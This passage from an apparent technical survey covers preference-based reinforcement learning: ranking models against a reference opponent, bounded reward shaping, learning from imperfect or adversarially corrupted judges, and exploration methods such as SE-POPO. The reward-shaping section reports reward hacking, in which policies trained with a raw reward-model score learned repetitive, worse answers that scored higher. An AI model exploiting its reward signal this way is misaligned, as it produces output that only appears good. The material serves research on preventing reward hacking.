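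With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ ranged from 0.818 with the worst opponent, o3, to 0.957 with the best, Gemma 3 27B. These values correspond to 21 and 5 disagreements among 231 pairs. o3 was the strongest model in the set, while Gemma 3 27B was in the middle. Very weak models were also poor opponents, because when an opponent loses or wins almost every time, its results do little to distinguish the other models. The pattern was the same for the other judges and on AlpacaEval. The choice of opponent affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

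Agreement with human votes was much lower and varied more, from 0.324 with o3 as the opponent (roughly a third of pairs in the wrong order) to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B (roughly a fifth). Gemma 3 27B, which best reproduced the judge's own all-pairs ranking, reached only 0.514. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the judge rather than the opponent, and choosing a different opponent would not remove it.

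Both studies rank finished models that were not trained to beat the opponents they were compared with. The studies are good evidence that a ranking based on L changes with the reference, but they don't measure how much worse a policy becomes when a learner optimises against a badly chosen reference. The change in ranking also isn't a problem for a company that only wants to replace its approved controller, unless the company treats a 70 per cent win rate as a general measure of driving quality.

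### From win probability to a training reward

Despite these problems, Zhang and Ranganath justify maximising win probability on the basis of what preference data contain. They place two requirements on any score for a model. When there is only one prompt and each side has one response, the score must be an increasing function h of the probability of winning. When prompts or responses are random, the score must be the average of these single-case scores, weighted by how often each case occurs. They prove that the only scores that meet both requirements have the form E[h(p)], where p is the judge's probability of preferring the model's response to the opponent's.

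With h(p) = p, this score is L. With h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, each term is a reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model, so the score is V(π) − V(π₀). Both choices of h satisfy the requirements, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. The argument therefore supports comparing a policy with an opponent, but it doesn't determine how much a crash should count.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already used the same family as a training objective. Their ΨPO maximises

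E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the learner's response, y′ is a response from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. KL is a measure of how far the learner's behaviour has moved from that of π_ref, and in this formula τ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The formula keeps two roles apart, since μ is the opponent and π_ref is the anchor. If Ψ is the log-odds, the best policy is the one that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback would find by maximising expected reward with the same penalty. If Ψ leaves p unchanged, the first term is the chance of beating μ.

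Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue for the bounded version because it handles small samples better. Suppose the true probability that y beats y′ is 0.8 and the company has three labels for this pair. The chance that all three favour y is 51 per cent. If they do, the estimated probability is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the best policy under the log-odds objective never produces y′, however strong the penalty is. If Ψ leaves p unchanged, the same three labels can contribute at most 1 to the objective, and the penalty still has an effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that this is less of a problem for standard training in practice, because its reward models underfit, which keeps the rewards finite.

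The log-odds would in principle rank A above B, but we can't get the numbers this requires from the labels. If a crash loses 100 comparisons out of 100, the data are compatible with any win probability below about 3 per cent, and so with any reward difference below about −3.5. We need another source, such as a separate safety rule or an estimate of the harm, to decide whether the crash is worth −5 or −1,000.

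*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses win probability against a reference to train language models. A reward model assigns a score r to the learner's response and scores r_ref to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. The training reward is σ(r − r_ref), averaged over the reference responses, where σ is the logistic function. Its expected value is L with the reward model in place of the judge's true preferences. Training starts from the reference model, and a small KL penalty also anchors the learner to it.

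The logistic curve is meant to limit reward hacking. A reward model can make large mistakes on unusual responses. If it gives a score of 50 to a long, repetitive answer that is no better than the reference's, and 3 to a real improvement, ordinary training favors the repetitive answer far more strongly. The curve converts these scores to 1.00 and 0.95, so the policy gains little more from the repetitive answer than from the real improvement. The same flattening that hides how bad a response is at the bottom of the scale therefore protects against overestimates at the top.

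In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model agreed with about 70 per cent of held-out preference labels. After one pass through the data, they measured the length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rate was 70.8 per cent with the shaped reward but only 0.1 per cent with the raw reward, because the reward model's score kept rising while the responses got worse.

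Comparison with other methods suggests that bounding the reward matters more than using a reference. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum, without a reference, reached 67.0 per cent. Centring did seem to help, since S-shaped curves did better when the reference's score was subtracted first. The learner starts as a copy of the reference, so the difference in scores starts near zero, where the curve is steepest and a small improvement changes the reward most. One reference response per prompt was enough for good results, although the default was ten.

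On a second dataset, with three further base models and GPT-5-nano as judge, the advantage of shaping the reward depended on the model. Training with the raw reward collapsed for Gemma2-9B, whose win rate fell to zero, and for Llama3.1-8B, whose win rate stayed above 60 per cent with the shaped reward. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. Two of the authors also judged 200 pairs from the shaped Gemma2-2B runs and preferred the trained model in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of them, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 per cent. Fu and colleagues note that shaping does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before the model gets worse.

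Another method in the comparison uses the logarithm of the logistic curve, which is bounded above but not below. It would reject the gamble, since A would average −0.31 and B about −200. In the Gemma2-2B experiment it reached only 47.6 per cent, slightly worse than the starting model. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the curve, because this method also subtracts a high percentile of the reference's scores instead of the score of each reference response. The experiment also used ordinary dialogue data, where a bad response does little harm, so protection against severe losses could not improve the result.

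## How a learner keeps regret low, even with unreliable judges

To maximise L, a learner has to estimate it from judges' labels, and judges make both systematic and random mistakes. Shi and colleagues therefore let M judges, such as a passenger, a safety engineer and a trained reward model, label every pair of drives. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences (RL-MSIP, March 2026), has a bound on win-probability regret that depends on the judges' maximum total error.

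### A budget for the judges' errors

In episode k, let p_k be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's drive to the reference's, and let p_k(m) be the probability that judge m prefers it. Shi and colleagues assume that, for every judge m,

|p_1(m) − p_1| + |p_2(m) − p_2| + … + |p_K(m) − p_K| ≤ ω.

The imperfection budget is ω. Ordinary noise does not count against it. If the ideal judge would prefer a drive with probability 0.60, a judge who also prefers it with probability 0.60 uses none of the budget, even after picking the other drive. A judge who prefers it with probability 0.65 uses 0.05. The errors may depend on anything that has happened so far, so a judge can be accurate for months and then misjudge a new manoeuvre. The judges' labels must be independent of one another given the two drives.

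A simpler way to limit errors is to cap the number of flipped labels. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a one-step problem in which an adversary sees the two options and the true label and may flip up to C labels. Over T rounds with d features, their algorithm has regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function, and they prove that this is nearly the best possible. In their experiments, it had lower regret than existing dueling-bandit algorithms under several kinds of flipping. The budget ω also covers milder errors. For example, an error of 0.05 in each of 200 episodes uses 10 of the budget, as much as flipping ten labels about which the ideal judge was certain.

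### How a few bad labels can mislead a learner for good

The obvious method is to average the M labels in each episode, fit a model to the averages, and add a bonus that allows only for random noise. Suppose there are five judges, 10,000 episodes and two candidate controllers. Controller A would win 60 per cent of its comparisons with the approved controller, and B would win 50 per cent. For A's first 20 drives, each judge prefers it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, perhaps because its braking feels unfamiliar. After that, all five are accurate. The total error per judge is at most 20 × 0.5 = 10, so ω = 10.

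With five labels per drive and δ = 0.1, the upper confidence bound formula gives a bonus of about 1.44/√N after N drives. After 13 drives, A's score is typically 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. B's score starts higher and is still near 0.51 after almost 10,000 drives, so the learner stops choosing A after about 13 drives. It never reaches A's 21st drive, when the judges would have become accurate. The learner loses 0.1 in nearly every episode, so its regret is about 1,000.

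This loss grows in proportion to K, while the total error that causes it needs to grow only with the logarithm of K. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) describes a similar earlier result, in which an attacker makes a linear bandit algorithm choose a particular action in almost every round by altering rewards by a total amount that grows only logarithmically.

Shi and colleagues give their own counterexample, with regret of order ω√K (or K, if that is smaller). They use a one-step problem with a linear link, in which all the judges make the same errors. Averaging the labels divides the noise variance by M but leaves the bias unchanged, so the learner faces a linear bandit with altered rewards. They cite earlier work for the size of the regret and don't construct the sequence of errors that would cause it.

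The work they cite supports a weaker claim. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual analysis gives an upper bound on regret with a term C√K, where C is the total alteration of the rewards. Its lower bound shows that an algorithm that is near-optimal with accurate rewards can have regret proportional to K, but only once C is of order √K. With K = 10,000, √K is 100, so a budget of 10 is well below that level. The example with controllers A and B shows that small budgets are dangerous too. Its regret of about 1,000 happens to equal ω√K for these numbers.

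### Giving unfamiliar comparisons less weight

If every controller had a separate record, the learner could easily guard against the judges' errors. After N drives with a controller, those errors can shift its average by at most ω/N, so the learner could add ω/N to the controller's score. In the example, the learner would then keep trying A until the accurate labels outweighed the early ones. The extra regret would be about ω log K per controller.

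With thousands of candidate controllers, however, the learner has to share information between them through features such as hard braking or distance to cyclists, so one wrong label affects the estimates for many controllers. The first step of RL-MSIP limits this effect.

In each episode, RL-MSIP fits a reward function R to the judges' past labels by weighted least squares, with σ(R(τ) − R(τ₀)) as the predicted win probability. The confidence set contains every comparison function of this form whose predictions on past comparisons are close to those of the best fit. The comparison bonus for a new pair of drives reflects how far a function in this set can exceed the best fit on that pair.

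The weights follow a method that He and colleagues devised for linear bandits with visible rewards. Let u measure how unfamiliar a drive's features are. If a drive resembles N earlier drives and no others, u is about 1/√N. The drive's weight is

w = min(1, α/u),

where α is a threshold. With α = 0.1, a drive that resembles 400 earlier ones has u = 0.05 and full weight. One that resembles only four has u = 0.5 and weight 0.2.

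Labels on unfamiliar drives influence the fit most, so errors in them do the most damage. On the confidence set's scale, a label that is wrong by c shifts the fit by up to c·u. The weight reduces this to at most c·α, so errors that total ω shift the fit by at most αω.

In a linear model with d features, the confidence set then needs a width of order √(d/M) to allow for noise and αω to allow for bias. The uncertainties of the drives add up, over K episodes, to at most about √(dK) for drives with full weight and d/α for the others. Regret is at most of the order of the product:

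(√(d/M) + αω) × (√(dK) + d/α).

Setting α = √(d/M)/ω makes this 2d√(K/M) + 2dω. If every drive had full weight, the allowance for bias would be ω instead of αω, and multiplying it by √(dK) would give a term of order ω√K. With the weights, the ω term is 2dω, which does not grow with K.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to nonlinear models. It measures how unfamiliar a new case is by how much two functions that agree on past data can disagree about that case. RL-MSIP adapts this idea to comparisons.

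In RL-MSIP, an episode's weight depends on how uncertain the model is about that pair of drives, not on whether the labels look wrong, although Shi and colleagues describe the weights as reducing the influence of unreliable episodes. All M labels in an episode get the same weight, and RL-MSIP does not identify which judge is mistaken.

### Predicting what a new controller would do

The second step estimates the transition probabilities, which the learner needs to predict the drives that an untried controller would produce. RL-MSIP uses value-targeted regression, which concentrates on the consequences that affect planning, because estimating the probability of every possible traffic situation would take an enormous amount of data.

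For each recorded step, the learner chooses a function V, which assigns a value to every possible next state, before it sees which state follows. It then fits the dynamics model to predict the average of V. Suppose a lane change leads to a state worth 8 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 2 otherwise. The correct prediction is 7.4. Each observation gives 8 or 2, but the observations are correct on average because the learner fixed V in advance. The fit does not penalize a model for confusing two traffic situations of equal value.

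The judges' errors can change which situations the learner records, but not how traffic responds to a car. If judges underrate left turns across traffic, the learner will try fewer and have little data about them. Shi and colleagues call this a hidden effect of imperfect feedback. They weight the transition data by unfamiliarity to stop this effect from adding another term of order ω√K to the regret.

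The second set of weights may not be necessary. The proof shows that the transition data remain unbiased whatever policies produce them, and the standard argument for adding up uncertainty works for any sequence of policies. The weights may even be why this step adds a term proportional to ω to the final bound.

### Choosing the policy with the highest upper bound

In the third step, RL-MSIP gives each policy a score:

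UCB(π) = estimated win probability + expected comparison bonus + expected dynamics bonuses for both runs.

The learner runs the policy with the highest score. This keeps it from ruling out a controller on too little evidence, as the naive learner did with A.

The score also gives the regret bound. With high probability, the true comparison function and the true dynamics are in their confidence sets, so UCB(π) is at least L(π) for every policy. As in the bandit case, the loss in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimated the policy it chose. For example, if the best controller has a win probability of 0.70 and the learner runs one with a score of 0.80 and a true win probability of 0.62, the loss is 0.08 and the overestimate is 0.18. The proof shows that the overestimate is at most twice the expected bonuses.

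The bonuses add up slowly because two models that agree closely on all the earlier cases can disagree about the next one only a limited number of times. The eluder dimension measures this limit as the length of the longest sequence of cases in which such a disagreement is possible at every step. For a linear preference model, it is roughly the number of features.

The proof has a gap in how it handles the reference. The score includes uncertainty about how the reference's run will go, and the proof works only if this uncertainty shrinks over time. However, RL-MSIP records transitions only from the learner's runs. If the approved controller often uses a motorway that the learner's controllers avoid, the uncertainty about motorway driving may never shrink. Recording the reference's transitions as well would fix this with little extra work, since the company makes those drives anyway.

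### Keeping only part of the past

The fourth step subsamples the data for the next episode's calculations. If RL-MSIP kept all the data, the bonuses would depend on the whole weighted history, and a few influential drives could change them greatly. The number of possible bonus functions could then become too large for a statistical guarantee that has to hold for all of them at once. Ye and colleagues also used subsampling to solve this problem in episodic processes.

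RL-MSIP measures the importance of each past comparison by the largest share it can have in the total squared disagreement between two models. It is more likely to keep comparisons that are more important. A comparison with a 0.25 probability of being kept counts four times if it is kept, so the totals are still right on average. RL-MSIP subsamples the transition data in the same way.

This introduces an approximation error ε, which adds HKε to the regret bound for general models. The added term grows in proportion to K unless ε shrinks as K grows, and it stays below √K only if ε is less than 1/(H√K). But the limit on the number of comparisons that RL-MSIP keeps is proportional to 1/ε². When ε is that small, the limit is larger than K, and the theory no longer guarantees that the step discards anything. The bounds for linear models leave out the approximation term.

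### The regret bounds

Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, and rewards are linear in d_T known features of a drive. Shi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of order

d_T√(K/M) + d_T·ω,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives √(K/M) + ω for 10,000 episodes, leaving out d_T and all constants.

| Number of judges | ω = 0 | ω = 10 | ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
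| 1 | 100 | 110 | 600 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 545 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 510 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 | 501 |

With five judges and a budget of ω = 10, the total is 55, compared with 1,000 for the ω√K of naive averaging. Adding judges helps most until √(K/M) falls to about ω. Going from five judges to 100 lowers the total from 55 to 20, but going from 100 to 10,000 lowers it by only another 9.

If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and they are linear in d_P features, the bound becomes

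d_T√(K/M) + ω(d_T + H·d_P) + √(H²·d_P³·K).

Adding judges does not shrink the last term, because they all watch the same two drives and so provide no more information about traffic than one judge would. The paper's abstract gives the rate as √(K/M) + ω and omits this term, which can be much larger than the rest. With only ten steps per drive and d_P = 1, the omitted term is 1,000 for 10,000 episodes.

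For the driving controller with H = 6,000, the term is at least 6,000√K. Regret per episode is at most 1, so total regret cannot exceed K, and the bound is uninformative until the company has made more than 36 million drives. If the learner made only 20 high-level decisions per drive, that threshold would fall to 400 drives. Both figures assume d_P = 1 and ignore constants. The theory is therefore far more relevant to short sequences of decisions than to control at ten decisions a second.

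Shi and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence on how large the constants are or how well an approximate version would perform. Their section on linear models also appears to leave the features of the reference's drive out of the win probability. The formula there is σ(⟨φ(τ), θ⟩), where φ(τ) lists the features of the learner's drive and θ their weights. If both drives are worth 2, this formula gives 0.88, although two equal drives should each win half the time. The paper's general definition gives σ(⟨φ(τ) − φ(τ₀), θ⟩), which is correct. Using the difference doesn't change the number of features and at most doubles the feature vector's maximum norm, so it should affect only the constants.

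### Why no learner can do much better

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, some problem within the budget causes regret of at least order

max(√(dHK/M), ω),

up to logarithmic factors and the limit of K. The proof uses one problem for each part of the maximum.

For the first part, all the judges are perfect and a drive consists of a single choice among d controllers. One controller beats the reference with probability ½ + Δ, and the others do so with probability ½. Telling the better controller's labels from fair coin flips takes about 1/Δ² labels. Each run gives M labels, so the learner needs about 1/(MΔ²) runs of each controller, or d/(MΔ²) in total. If Δ is a small enough multiple of √(d/(MK)), then K episodes are too few, and the learner runs the wrong controller in a constant fraction of them. Its regret is then of order KΔ, which is √(dK/M). With ten controllers,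 five judges and 10,000 episodes, Δ is of order 0.014. Shi and colleagues work out this one-step case and cite standard constructions for the extra factor of √H.

For the second part, there are two controllers and two possible worlds. In one world the first controller wins with probability ½ + Δ and the second with probability ½, and in the other world these are reversed. Here Δ is the smaller of ω/K and ¼. Every judge ignores the drives and flips a fair coin. The coin's probability is wrong by at most Δ in each episode, so the total error stays within ω. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, the learner runs the worse controller half the time on average over the two worlds, whatever it does, and loses KΔ/2. With K = 10,000 and ω = 10, the judges are never wrong by more than 0.001, but the expected regret is at least 5 in one of the worlds.

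With known dynamics, the upper and lower bounds therefore depend on K, M and ω in the same way. With unknown dynamics and many judges, the bounds are far apart because the lower bound falls towards ω, while the upper bound still includes the regret from learning the dynamics.

### Judges who are wrong every time

A small ω is a strong assumption because ω adds up the judge's errors over all episodes. Suppose a judge is wrong by 0.05 in every episode, perhaps preferring smooth drives with probability 0.65 when the ideal judge would prefer them with probability 0.60. Then ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and 50,000 after a million. The term d_T·ω grows in proportion to K, so the bound on the average loss per episode stays at 0.05·d_T however long the learner runs. With 20 features, the bound is 1 per episode, which guarantees nothing.

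The budget also has to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run. The learner could run the controller that a judge misjudges most in every one of the 10,000 episodes. If the judge's taste never changes, the same error recurs each time, so a budget of 10 would require an average error of no more than 0.001 for every controller. It is hard to see how a company could establish this for human judges. The budget is more plausible for errors that stop, such as a misunderstanding that training corrects or a faulty reward model that engineers replace.

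A constant bias may do less harm than the bound allows. The budget is 500 in all the cases below, but the loss can differ. If judges add 0.05 to the win probability of every controller, the best one still has the highest score, and the learner can find it. If they add 0.05 only to aggressive controllers, an aggressive controller that truly wins 66 per cent can appear better than a gentle one that wins 70 per cent. The learner then loses 0.04 per episode even with unlimited data. In general, if no win probability is off by more than 0.05, choosing the judges' top-rated policy loses at most 0.10 per episode, because the judges may underrate the best policy by 0.05 and overrate the chosen one by 0.05.

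Adding judges does not solve the problem if they share the same bias. Suppose the ideal probability is 0.60 and every judge prefers the learner's drive with probability 0.65. The average label has a mean of 0.65 whatever the size of the panel, but its standard deviation falls from 0.21 with five labels to 0.02 with 500, so a larger panel only makes the learner more confident in the wrong number. If judges are biased in different directions, their errors partly cancel in the average. The bound does not account for this cancellation, because it assumes only that each judge stays within ω.

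Disagreement between judges can show that ω is large. If passengers prefer the learner's drive in 70 per cent of comparisons and engineers prefer it in 50 per cent of the same ones, at least one group must differ from the ideal judge by an average of 0.10 or more, apart from sampling error. Over 10,000 episodes, ω would be at least 1,000. This holds even if both groups have reasonable but different priorities, because the theory measures everyone against a single ideal judge. Agreement is much weaker evidence that ω is small, since judges who share a bias also agree.

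RL-MSIP also needs a value for ω in advance to set its weights and confidence sets. If the company guesses too high, the bound weakens, and if it guesses too low, the only remaining guarantee is that regret is at most K. For known dynamics, Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which keeps regret at order d_T√(K/M) as long as the true budget is no larger than the default. With five judges, the default is about 45 for 10,000 episodes, or an average error of 0.0045 per episode, but the average falls to 0.00045 for a million episodes.

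He et al. show that some version of this dilemma is unavoidable in linear bandits. If an algorithm's regret is at most R when rewards are accurate, then altering the rewards by a total of order R/d can make its regret proportional to K. Algorithms that learn quickly from accurate rewards have a small R, so a small alteration is enough to cause this.

### Current rates when the learner chooses both policies

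Most regret bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning apply to a learner that chooses both sides of each comparison. *Dueling RL* (2021) gave an early finite-time guarantee for rewards that depend on a whole trajectory, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues achieved √K regret for general models with the PbOP algorithm. Three more recent results show how the rate depends on the assumptions.

*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves a regret bound of order √T over T episodes for a broad class of models. It introduces an algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, and a new version of the eluder dimension that accounts for both long trajectories and comparative feedback. For linear dynamics with d features, the bound is dH√T multiplied by the larger of H^1.5 and 1/κ, where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. The paper concludes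 that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards. This conclusion is about how regret grows with T, and the other factors in the bound can still be large.

Pavlovic and colleagues (May 2026) use kernel models, which assume that rewards and dynamics are smooth functions but don't require a short list of features. Their algorithm adds random noise to its estimates to encourage exploration, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes, whereas PbOP has to search the whole space of policies. The price of this flexibility is a slower rate, of order

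K^(1 − 0.5(β − 1)²/(β(β + 1))),

where β is greater than 1 and is larger for smoother functions. With β = 2, the exponent is about 0.92. Halving the average regret per episode then takes 4,096 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a rate of √K. With β = 11 the exponent is 0.62, and it approaches 0.5 as β grows.

Pavlovic and colleagues measure regret in hidden reward, so their bound also depends on how flat the link function is. With ten steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by as much as 10. At that difference, the logistic curve is so flat that the factor 1/σ′ reaches about 22,000. Shi and colleagues measure regret in win probability, so they don't need to convert it back into reward, and their bound doesn't include this factor.

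*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026; first posted July 2025) lets preferences change arbitrarily between episodes. At every state, the learner shows two of n options and sees which one wins, as when a website shows a user two items and records the click. The pair shown can also affect the next state. Each option's quality is its Borda score, the chance that it beats a randomly chosen option, and the learner competes with the best fixed policy in hindsight. With S states and known dynamics, the best achievable regret over K episodes is of order (H³Sn)^(1/3)·K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and capped at the trivial limit of HK.

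The exponent of 2/3 comes from exploration. To estimate Borda scores, the algorithm compares two random options with a small probability ρ at each state. Over K episodes, these comparisons add about ρK to the regret and noise in the estimates adds about √(K/ρ), ignoring other factors. The two terms are equal when ρ = K^(−1/3), and each is then K^(2/3). For 10,000 episodes this is about 464, compared with 100 for √K.

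The two kinds of theory treat changing preferences in opposite ways. If passengers gradually come to prefer gentler driving, Tsuchiya and colleagues include the new preferences in what the learner should satisfy. RL-MSIP compares every label with one unchanging ideal judge, so the same shift counts against the imperfection budget.

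## What a weak reference can no longer teach

The regret bounds of Shi and colleagues hold for any reference policy, however weak. But once the learner beats the reference almost every time, the labels give little information about which of the learner's policies is better. Suppose one driving controller always scores 6 more than the approved reference controller, and another always scores 7 more. With the logistic link, they win 99.75 and 99.91 per cent of their comparisons with the reference. If the judge compared the two directly, the better one would win 73 per cent of the time.

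Comparing the two controllers directly takes about 15 labels before the better one's lead is twice its standard error. Comparing each controller with the reference instead takes about 5,500 labels per controller to reach the same certainty, or roughly 750 times as many labels in total.

### Where the exponential comes from

The slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference x is

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)).

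For large x this is close to e^(−x), so each extra unit of lead over the opponent divides the slope by about 2.7. A small improvement δ in reward raises the chance of winning by only σ′(x)·δ. The labels also become less noisy, because the variance of a win-or-lose label is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), the same expression as the slope. The number of labels needed to detect the improvement is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect:

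σ′(x)/(σ′(x)·δ)² = 1/(σ′(x)·δ²) ≈ e^x/δ².

| Lead over the opponent | Chance of winning | Labels needed, relative to an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 101 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 746 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,507 |

If rewards can differ by up to R_max, the number of comparisons needed can reach the order of exp(R_max). The curve is symmetric, so a learner that nearly always loses has the same difficulty.

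A fixed policy can cause a different exponential delay if it serves only as a baseline and never as the opponent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes this for an optimistic algorithm that rewards uncertainty relative to a fixed "calibration" policy but draws both responses from the learner. In its example, the calibration policy always gives the same response, which the learner may not produce for about exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the reward range and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the delay is about 22,000 rounds, and regret grows linearly throughout. Making the fixed policy the opponent removes this delay because its response then appears in every comparison, but the comparisons can still saturate.

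### Tiny win-probability regret, large reward regret

Suppose the controller that scores 7 is the best available and the learner runs the one that scores 6 for a thousand episodes. Its reward regret is 1,000, but its win-probability regret is only 1.6. If we ignore constants and the number of features, a bound of order √K allows a win-probability regret of about 32 over the same period, and it excludes this behaviour only after about 410,000 episodes.

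Dividing a bound on win-probability regret by the smallest slope gives a bound on reward regret that is larger by a factor of about exp(R_max). If the first bound is √(dT) over T rounds, then on the order of d·exp(2R_max)/ε² rounds are enough to guarantee an average reward shortfall of at most ε. The exponent is twice as large as in the calculation above because this argument does not use the fact that nearly certain labels have little noise.

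The conversion also requires the best policy to always produce the best possible outcome, which a driving controller can't do in random traffic. No conversion factor works for the controller described earlier, which wins more often but sometimes crashes, because it has large reward regret but no win-probability regret.

Saturation matters less to a company that only wants to replace its approved controller, since a win rate of 99.75 per cent is enough to show which one the judge prefers. Losses also still show clearly in the win rate. If a controller crashes on one drive in a hundred, its win rate falls by about one percentage point, six times the gap between the controllers that score 6 and 7. But the company can no longer learn efficiently how to improve drives that already beat the reference.

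### How much information real comparisons lose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured a milder form of saturation in language-model benchmarks. They call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives the two models different verdicts against the same opponent. The strongest opponent, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the opponent, 45 per cent of prompts were informative, averaged over all pairs of models, compared with 61 per cent for the best choice, o3 Mini.

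They then calculated how many prompts are needed to show that one model is better than another when it wins on 55 per cent of the informative prompts. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the test needs 617 informative prompts, or 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3. Both totals exceed the size of the benchmark, but the worst opponent requires only about 36 per cent more prompts than the best, not hundreds of times more.

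The difference probably arises because no model is uniformly ahead. Even o3 gives some weak answers, and on those prompts the judge can still tell its opponents apart. The judge also distinguished clear wins from slight ones, and with an average opponent, using that distinction reduces the number of prompts a test needs from 1,143 to 930. The severe figures in the table apply when the learner leads by a similar margin on every prompt and the judge reports only the winner.

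Checking for saturation also takes little data. With ten prompts and at least three models, estimates of each opponent's informativeness correlated above 0.86 with the results from the full dataset. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that the right opponent changes as the models being compared improve, so a benchmark has to keep recalibrating its choice. The same problem arises within a single training run as the learner improves.

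### Replacing the opponent as the learner improves

In *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues build this recalibration into their algorithm, SE-POPO. Its basic step, POPO, compares the learner's response to a prompt with one from a fixed policy called the sampler. POPO chooses the learner's policy by how well its implied rewards fit the past labels, plus a bonus for a high predicted chance of beating the sampler. After T rounds, POPO's regret, measured in win probability against the sampler, is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and a term that is negligible when the penalty for leaving the original model is small enough, and R_max does not appear in this bound.

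A lemma then converts win-probability regret into reward regret without an exponential factor, provided that the sampler is good enough. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the sampler's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If the two probabilities differ by at least 0.05, the right-hand side is at least R_max, which no reward gap can exceed. If they differ by less, both y* and y have rewards within 1.5 of the sampler's, where the logistic curve is still steep. With R_max = 10, the conversion factor is 200 instead of about 22,000.

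The initial model is usually not a good enough sampler, so SE-POPO improves it in stages:

1. It runs POPO for T rounds against the initial model.
2. It picks one of the T resulting policies at random and makes it the new sampler.
3. It repeats this about R_max times, then runs POPO once more and returns a policy from that last run.

Each stage can make progress even though its comparisons saturate. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the first sampler's response has reward 0, and POPO gets within 0.05 of the best achievable win probability. The best response almost always beats the sampler's, so the learner must win at least 95 per cent of the time, which requires a reward of at least 2.9. Against a sampler with reward 2.9, the same accuracy guarantees a reward of 5.9, and the next two stages guarantee 8.5 and 9.7. If the sampler's reward stayed at 0, the learner would need to get within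 0.000016 of the best win probability to guarantee 9.7.

SE-POPO needs on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best, because it runs about R_max stages that each use d·R_max⁶/ε². This is the first bound of its kind that is polynomial in R_max, but the seventh power is large. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, about 50 times smaller than exp(2R_max). At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while exp(2R_max) is only 22,000. A bound that grew as exp(R_max) would be smaller than SE-POPO's until R_max reached about 22, ignoring constants.

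The main theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in d known features. If rewards are linear in d features and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, win probabilities are generally not linear in those features, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Representing win probabilities linearly may take many more features, so some of the dependence on R_max could return through d.

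The 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues also bounds win-probability regret and refreshes the sampler at intervals, but it assumes linear rewards and bases its exploration bonus on uncertainty about the reward gap. To infer that gap from labels, the theory divides by the smallest slope of the logistic curve, which makes the bonus grow roughly as e^S, where S limits the size of the gap. Replacing the opponent therefore does not remove the exponential from a bound unless the analysis also avoids that division. The practical version replaces the e^S factor with one scaled to past data. The theory also assumes that new comparisons keep covering every direction of the feature space, which becomes harder to satisfy as the learner and its sampler settle on the same answers.

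### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

Chen, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a separate preference model as judge. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and XPO, which has a different bonus from SE-POPO's.

| Measure after the third round | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, training judge | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
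| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Length-corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

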